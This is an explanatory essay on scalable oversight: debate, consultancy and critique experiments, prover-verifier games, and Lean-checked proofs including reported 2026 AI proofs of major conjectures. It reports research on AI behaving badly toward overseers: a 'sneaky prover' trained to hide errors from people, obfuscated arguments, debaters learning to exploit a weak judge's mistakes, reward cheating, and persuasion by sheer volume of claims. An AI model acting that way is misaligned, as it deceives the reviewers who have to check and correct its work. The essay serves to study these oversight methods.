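Without a monitor, she could ask the agent what its video left out. The agent might reply with a long list that includes refunds, cancelled visits, public holidays and power cuts. It could easily write such a list for any program, and the list won't include midnight if the agent overlooked it. She would do better to ask which days, times and appointment lengths the video covered. If the agent answers that every test booking fell between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., she can see the gap herself, because she knows how late her clinic stays open.

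## Hearing the case against

The clinic manager can spot a gap in her agent's test bookings, but not a fault that shows only in the code. Somebody who understands the code could tell her where to look. In the Python experiment, people whose tests exposed a defect usually recognised it, so a reviewer who could not find a flaw alone may still be able to confirm one that someone points out.

In *critique*, a model lists the faults it finds in an output, and the reviewer decides which are real. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. Researchers mainly use consultancy as a comparison, because it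 resembles ordinary approval, in which people hear only one side.

### A debate about midnight

Suppose the manager asks one model to argue for approving the billing program and another to argue against it. The defender says the program has passed all its tests and its totals for last month match the bills the manager's staff worked out by hand. The opponent replies that the program adds up charges by date, so a visit that runs past midnight will appear twice. The defender answers that the program removes duplicates before it sends a bill. The opponent says it removes only duplicates with the same date, and suggests testing this by booking an invented patient from 11.40 p.m. to 12.20 a.m. and looking at the account for both days.

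The manager may not have followed the exchange about duplicates. The defender's answer was true and may have sounded decisive. But she can make the booking and see the two charges herself, regardless of which model argued better.

A critique could have led her to the same test. In a debate, she also hears a reply when an objection is mistaken. If the opponent wrongly claims that the program ignores refunds, the defender can tell her to enter a refund and watch the balance change. However, the opponent has to argue against every program, including sound ones, so she can't learn whether a program is sound from the mere fact that the opponent objects to it.

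A test can't settle some disagreements. If the two models disagree about whether the program will still work when the clinic has three times as many patients and a different price list, she may have to decide which argument is better. Most experiments on debate have studied judges who have to make that kind of decision.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help other people, who had not read the whole text, choose the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022)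 added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which also used questions about long texts. The debaters could see the text, but the judges could not. When people did the arguing, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy (p = .04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

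When AI models did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. The 2023 models argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often tell something was wrong without hearing from an opponent. Accuracy also varied a great deal between judges. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

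Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models to argue about texts hidden from the judge. They trained 30 crowdworkers for a week, then removed those who agreed least with the others or gave poor reasons for their answers. Debate helped human judges. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants, which argue for one answer unopposed, made them less accurate. This is the best evidence that persuasive skill can help judges when they hear the other side, but it comes from a setting that suits debate unusually well.

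Suppose a judge doesn't have the text of a story but could understand it. If the story says that a character left on Tuesday, a debater can quote the sentence, and the judge can see that it contradicts the claim that he left on Friday. The debate then works rather like a search, in which each side looks for passages that help its case.

The clinic manager, by contrast, could open the program's code whenever she liked, but she wouldn't understand a line quoted from it. The experiments with hidden texts are therefore better evidence about reviewers who lack time than about reviewers who lack expertise.

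Hearing two sides may also account for much of the benefit of debate, even when the sides don't answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this with a model as the judge. In "double consultancy", the judge read a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant arguing for one answer. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Rebuttals therefore added 0.3 percentage points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones.

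### When nothing is hidden

Later experiments removed the hidden text, at first with models as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent advantage for debate over letting the judge answer directly, according to the review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge assessed an answer it could already see, with help from a critic. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

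Two recent experiments used human judges. One, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the arguments and could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

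The consultancy results show how persuasive one side can be. The paper's figures imply that judges agreed with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong one. Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. Among the sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily have been due to chance (p = .2).

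Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no special access to documents. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" and the history of supersonic aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

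| Experiment | Who argued | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden text | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, hidden text | AI models | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, cited sources | AI models | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, nothing hidden | AI models | 49% | 58% |

The gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The researchers deliberately recruited about half of the judges from people with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debate had only made these judges unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. The percentages also imply that there were only about 90 judges in the debate group and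 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Still, 58% is better than expected from guessing, and the result is in the same direction as the COVID-19 one. Judges were also right more often when they felt confident after a debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled their single-judge debates with those that preceded group discussions, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. A clinic could approve a program only when its reviewer is confident after a debate, and send the other programs to a specialist.

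Having several judges also helped, as long as they voted instead of trying to agree. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after debates. People who discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate afterward than before.

### When people know the machine is usually right

In nearly all of these consultancies, the researchers chose which answer the consultant argued for, so that it was wrong about half the time. A judge who always trusted the consultant would score 50%. But a real system normally argues for its own answer, a setup researchers call *open consultancy*. If that answer is right three times in four, the same judge scores 75% without checking anything, so open consultancy is much harder to beat.

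In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested aids meant to counter that bias. They first examined transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people working with a model scored higher than the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But on the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who ended up with a wrong one (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and people who never consulted the model did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear for the questions about stories.

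Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This can produce a good score without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, whatever the question, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions. She answers those and accepts the model's answers to the rest, so she scores 76%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she scores 96%, only one point more than the model would alone.

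The reanalysis doesn't prove this happened, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would also link more messages with more mistakes. But the reanalysis shows that beating the model isn't enough to establish that people can supervise it.

The team then ran an experiment with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. Participants could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read a short argument by the model for each possible answer.

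The model alone scored 75%. People who saw no arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. People who saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. The paper's extended version (2025) adds that the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it fits the small advantage of two-sided explanations on wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' study.

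Checking lowered the score because people seem to have rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Across both groups, they were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, but they seem to have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer when asked again, so people didn't have to overrule it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. Recchia and colleagues point out that a more consistent model wouldn't provide these clues.

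### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave its 106 freelancers much better conditions. Each person answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online, without using AI. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

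This aid resembles the one that seemed most promising in the Python experiment, where people mainly needed to know what to test. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = .19). Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The list made people more hesitant about GPT-4's right answers but no more doubtful of its wrong ones.

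Poor questions were part of the problem. Specialists reviewed the questions GPT-4 had suggested for the 12 answers it got wrong, and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. A participant might follow every suggestion, find each point correct, and never check the point that mattered.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, which means looking for and favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. Failing to find an objection is good evidence only if you would probably have found one if it existed, and a person with 20 minutes and no training in surgery often wouldn't.

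The researchers note that these results cover short arguments and lists of questions, not full debates. But they also knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had beaten open consultancy by a leading model. Debate beat AI consultancy in the two experiments described above, but the consultants there argued for assigned answers, so the consultancy was not open.

### For and against on a reporting form

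A study of reporting illegal social-media posts gives a more hopeful result. European Union law requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and users have to say why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to find two illegal posts in a simulated feed and match each to the right provision of German law. One group had no help, another saw one recommended provision with a reason, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none recommended.

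For each person with AI help, the researchers made the AI wrong about one of the two posts. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision 74% of the time, compared with 46% for people who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, people who saw the arguments chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 87% for those who saw a recommendation. That last difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out that the arguments made people less accurate when the AI was right.

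The benefit was large when the AI wrongly favoured a provision that was closely related to the right one or too broad. It was much smaller when the provision had nothing to do with the post, probably because people more often rejected such advice anyway. This is encouraging, since reviewers most need help with plausible errors.

When the AI was right, people took longer to decide with arguments (a median of 236 seconds) than with a recommendation (204 seconds). The arguments helped people choose the right law more often, but did not improve the reasons they wrote in their reports.

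We can't tell from the study how much the opposing arguments themselves helped, because the group that saw them also had no provision highlighted in advance. Perhaps people chose better because nobody had suggested an answer, in which case hiding the recommendation would work as well and take less reading. A group that saw the options with neither a recommendation nor the AI's arguments would help separate the two effects. The unaided group partly serves that purpose, but the main accuracy tests compared only the two groups with AI help.

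Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take both differences at face value, showing arguments for and against adds 28 correct decisions per 100 wrong recommendations and loses about 5 per 100 right ones. It therefore increases the total number of correct decisions only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, people would make about three more mistakes per 100 decisions. A reviewer might still prefer to see both sides if accepting a wrong output does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

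### Does the better persuader win?

A judge who can't test the claims may side with whoever argues better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people in total, that compared AI with crowdworkers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

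The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they felt that the partner had made things up.

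This is a serious warning about consultancy but weaker evidence against debate. Each person heard from one persuader, and nobody answered its claims. The questions were also about which policies people favoured, so changing your mind wasn't a mistake the way approving a faulty program is. And two debaters can have the same word limit, which removes the advantage that mattered most here. The study still suggests that a human critic would struggle to argue against an AI system on equal terms unless somebody limited how much the system could write.

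Supporters of debate reply that honest arguments are easier to defend. Someone arguing for a false claim has to keep the story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. For example, the defender of the billing program can't explain away two charges on the invented patient's account.

The reply is weaker when an argument is long. A dishonest debater could present 50 plausible steps, one of them wrong, and the opponent might know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument* and have proposed forms of debate meant to prevent it. The judge may also have predictable weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which models were trained on debates judged by a weaker model. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned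 to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment, models trained with debate were less likely to gain reward by cheating than models trained with a standard method.

### An experiment that could settle it

If honest arguments are easier to defend, judges should become more accurate as both debaters become more skilled, which is what happened in Khan and colleagues' experiment. If instead the more persuasive debater wins regardless of the truth, accuracy should stay the same or fall. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with human judges who have all the relevant material but lack the expertise to assess it.

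The debaters should be models trained to win, even when they have to defend a wrong answer, since ordinary models may be bad at defending falsehoods. Carro and colleagues had to instruct theirs to keep to the assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. An honest debater's success against a weak opponent would be little evidence that it could beat one trained to win. It would also help to make one debater more skilled than the other and measure how large a disadvantage in skill the honest debater can overcome.

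Most of the outputs should be right, as they are in real work, and judges should know this. For comparison, one group would get open consultancy, seeing only the model's answer and its argument for that answer. The researchers should report separately how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

Finally, the judge should be able to run a test suggested by one of the debaters in half of the debates, and have only their arguments to go on in the other half. If accuracy falls with more skilful debaters only when the judge can't run a test, the danger comes from asking people to judge arguments, and a developer could reduce it by requiring critics to propose tests. If accuracy falls in both cases, skilful debaters can also steer people towards tests that miss the fault, as GPT-4's research questions often did.

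## Answers built to be checked

Explanations, videos and debates are meant to help a reviewer judge an output without changing it. Developers can also make the output itself easier to check, either by training a model to write solutions that a less capable reader can follow or by requiring a formal proof that a computer can check.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues call a solution *legible* if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. When they rewarded it only for right answers, its accuracy rose but its solutions became harder to read. It solved each problem in several ways, and later in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People checking these solutions became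 slower and less accurate.

To prevent this, the researchers used a *prover-verifier game*, an idea from 2021. A strong model, the *prover*, writes solutions. A much weaker model, the *verifier*, scores them and stands in for a human reviewer. Training goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. The *helpful prover* earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky prover* for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
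3. The researchers add these solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier, which should be harder to fool.
4. The prover trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

The two provers are the same model with different instructions. Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its batch. The helpful prover gains 0.8 and the sneaky prover loses 0.8 if the solution is right, and the reverse happens if it is wrong. Either prover loses a full point for any solution that doesn't beat the average, so both have to be convincing.

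Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right, and the verifier would accept all its solutions (*completeness*) and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write (*soundness*). The verifier's correct acceptance rate would then be 100% and its false acceptance rate 0%. No real pair of models achieves this, so the researchers looked for progress towards it.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became much subtler. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade included speculation about whether the seller's relatives had pressured him. A later one calculated how much paint two flatmates needed to cover 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed logically from that mistake.

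### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half the solutions each person saw were right. With each round of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, although the trained model solved many more problems.

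People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This result is less reliable because it comes from a pilot study of ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgments. If the result holds, the training also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes from people.

Making solutions clearer reduced accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

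The experiment is good evidence that training can make solutions easier for people to check, because it measured people's accuracy rather than their opinions. But the participants were checking school arithmetic under a time limit, so they lacked time more than expertise. The clinic manager couldn't read the billing program however clearly the agent wrote it.

The training also needs problems with known answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the training signals mostly rewarded models for being convincing, and people accepted more wrong outputs. The prover-verifier game avoids this because the researchers know which solutions are right and penalise the helpful prover for convincing mistakes. For work that nobody can mark, developers would have to train on easier problems and hope that the model still writes clearly on the harder ones.

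The verifier also can't be too weak. It worked well with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have helped, but they suspect that some verifiers are too limited to check the work. The same may be true of some human reviewers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either, because the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

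### One model to solve, another to explain

The tax may exist partly because one model has to both solve the problem and make its solution easy to check. The notes that help a model solve a problem may be hard for anyone else to follow. Kim and Lee therefore trained a *solver* only to find right answers, and a separate *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers.

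The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that this gap may exaggerate the benefit of a translator, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They also used much weaker models than today's best.

The translations were not tested on people. This matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time and the translator had to keep its wrong answers. Translating a wrong answer could make the mistake easier to find, or it could tidy up the reasoning and hide the mistake. The game is designed to encourage translations that make mistakes easier to find, but the accuracy figures would be the same either way.

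### Replacing the verifier with fixed rules

A verifier that learned from examples may have weaknesses that a prover can exploit. Some researchers instead check answers with a program that applies fixed rules of logic. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a fairly small model that learned to write each step of its reasoning as a formal claim. A separate program tries to prove each claim, and training rewards the model for steps that pass.

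*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) gives an example of a mistake that sounds reasonable but that a logic checker would reject. A model concludes that Alex lacks access because all managers have access and Alex isn't a manager. This doesn't follow, because people who aren't managers may have access too.

The checker can only assess the problem it is given. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate questions into programs for Z3, an automatic logic solver, and to correct the programs using its feedback. They kept only training examples that were "correct, non-trivial, grounded, and executable", because a program could run and give the right answer yet have little to do with the question.

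### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in an exact language, and a small program called the *kernel* uses fixed rules to check that every step follows from the basic axioms or from something already proved.

Suppose a proof has established that every Tuesday appointment produces one charge and that Mr Lund's appointment is on Tuesday. The next step concludes that his appointment produces one charge. The kernel checks that the rule covers all Tuesday appointments and that his is one of them. This check requires no knowledge of clinics and is the same whether a person or an AI system suggested the step. An AI system can therefore find proofs by any method, even guessing, because the kernel will reject a wrong guess.

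The kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. According to Hindustan Times, versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. If several kernels accept the same proof, a checking error is very unlikely.

A proof can still pass without establishing what a reader thinks it does. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the main dangers. An author can add an axiom that assumes something that needed proof, or write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. Anything that depends on the missing part will still pass. A command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals both.

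Finally, the formal statement may not mean what its title suggests. No command can detect this, and extra kernels don't help because they all check the same statement. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

### "No booking is charged twice"

Suppose the clinic manager asks her agent to prove that no booking is charged twice. The agent returns a proof of this statement:

```
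theorem no_booking_charged_twice :
    ∀ b : Booking, (chargesFor b).length ≤ 1
```

In words, each booking has at most one charge. The proof has no gaps or extra axioms, and every kernel accepts it. But a patient who arrives at 11.40 p.m. and leaves at 12.20 a.m. still pays twice.

The problem is the definition of "Booking", which counts every line on the program's daily appointment lists as a booking. The late appointment has one line on Tuesday's list and one on Wednesday's. In Lean it is two bookings with one charge each, so the theorem is true, but the manager took "booking" to mean a visit.

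The statement is also weak because "at most one" includes zero, so a program that never charged anybody would satisfy it. A better statement would require exactly one charge per visit, counting the charges on all dates.

The manager can find the fault without writing Lean by asking how many bookings an appointment from 11.40 p.m. to 12.20 a.m. counts as under the definition. If the answer is two, the proof is about the wrong thing. She should also ask somebody to confirm that the proof is about the program the clinic will run, not a simplified copy.

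This is much less work than checking the program, but she may still overlook midnight when she reads the definition. If she insists on a proof, she also has to reject any sound program that the agent can't prove correct. Leike accepts the same tradeoff for code without evidence.

### Seventeen million lines

The agent in the clinic example wrote both the program and the statement, whereas mathematicians wrote the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had proved it. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. If true, the hypothesis would show how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

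On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He also posted a four-page note, but no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He wrote that his account of those parts, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", but that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

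The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their announcement, which was endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. The communities had run several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

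Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed that the statement was identical to the one already in Mathlib. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, while a person reading one line per second without a break would need about 200 days to read it.

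Sutherland also examined whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps test a formal statement, because one that was too weak shouldn't be enough to prove them. The clinic manager could similarly check whether her theorem implies that a patient who visits three times in March gets exactly three charges for those visits.

Other people soon made the proof much shorter. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explained the central argument in 15 steps. Two other accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, try to reconstruct the proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the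 work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full by the start of December.

By then, critics had raised minor technical points but found no serious error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, it can award the prize only after a solution has been published, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

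### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, announced in September 2026, came with both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the paper and the code sometimes prove different things in different ways, so the code does not necessarily confirm the paper.

One step in the paper guarantees that the result is smooth to a certain degree if the input is smooth enough. To control the result's first *m* derivatives (measures of how quickly it changes), the paper requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, a stronger assumption for the same conclusion. In another step, which concerns the fluid's pressure, the code reaches a different limit from the paper's by a different argument.

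They use a small example to show how such differences can arise. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of this, which claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, however, the expression is 1 and that product is −1. The user asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the user's argument would have accepted an incorrect proof.

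An AI system doing this kind of translation revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem and does not use the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system has to find another proof to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether programs halt. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as the researchers did.

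They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper still has to check it.

The same problem can affect any explanation that comes with proved work. Suppose the clinic's agent proves that every visit produces exactly one charge, and adds a note that says the program removes duplicate charges at the end of the night. The note could be false even if the theorem is true. The manager could still safely approve the program, but a programmer who relied on the note when later changing the program might introduce the fault the proof had ruled out. A video about a proved theorem needs to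 be checked separately for the same reason.

### Secret and shared proofs

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The company published the model's output for two other results that day, but kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This precaution is reasonable, but until then, other mathematicians can't check the claim.

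OpenAI had earlier announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the conjecture 80 years ago, according to Futurism. Mathematicians wrote their own exposition of the disproof. Lean's website lists a formal proof of 1.2 million lines, made with human involvement and submitted to the Lean Eval project in July 2026. People can therefore study the argument and have a computer check the result, though each version needs its own check.

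A few months before the full proof, Anthropic did something similar with a smaller result about Riemann's function. Claude wrote a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician studied the paper, while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version. Other mathematicians therefore had something to read from the start, although everyone who did this work was at Anthropic.

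### Is certainty enough?

The strongest argument that certainty is enough comes from what mathematicians do with theorems. They can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many results depend on a broader version of the Riemann Hypothesis, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof would confirm a large body of them immediately. (The Lean proof covers an important part of the broader version, but not all of it.)

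Human review isn't perfect either. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a reviewer found a serious flaw that took another year to fix. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, "and that's fine". Mathematicians have used computers to check the cases of the four-colour theorem since 1976. Tao told the same publication that requiring AI systems to write formal proofs "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but incorrect arguments.

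Other mathematicians object that a checked proof can fail to explain why a result is true, which is what they most want to know. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions to the Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

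Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, makes the more practical objection in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that people who understand a proof may be able to extend it, create new fields and form new conjectures. He thought mathematicians could turn the AI's proof into a readable account of fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. The short versions and Rubinstein's 15 steps suggest that people can become certain a proof is correct and later come to understand it, at least when its author releases it.

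Mathematicians can also use a proof before anyone has checked or understood it, though this is riskier. According to Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, an AI proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, helped the number theorist Dongryul Kim simplify his own work. Nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, any result that depends on it will need another proof.

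More than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, published in 2026 before the Riemann announcement. It warns that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who signed it, added that AI systems can produce incorrect arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs. The declaration asks researchers to say when and how they used AI, to cite their sources carefully and to make a person responsible for the final result. It doesn't call for a ban (Vels, 2026, *AI in math*).

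Tao also signed the declaration, which fits his support for formal proofs. Convincing but wrong arguments are a good reason to want proofs that a computer can check. But even when the kernel accepts a proof, people still have to take responsibility for the paper, cite earlier work and check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to accept a theorem as true can rely on a checked proof of the right statement, which is usually more reliable than ordinary peer review, but someone who wants to extend the method or teach the subject needs to understand the argument. The clinic manager is mostly in the first position. She needs to know that her patients will pay once, and she can leave the details to whoever maintains the program.

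### What nobody can state formally

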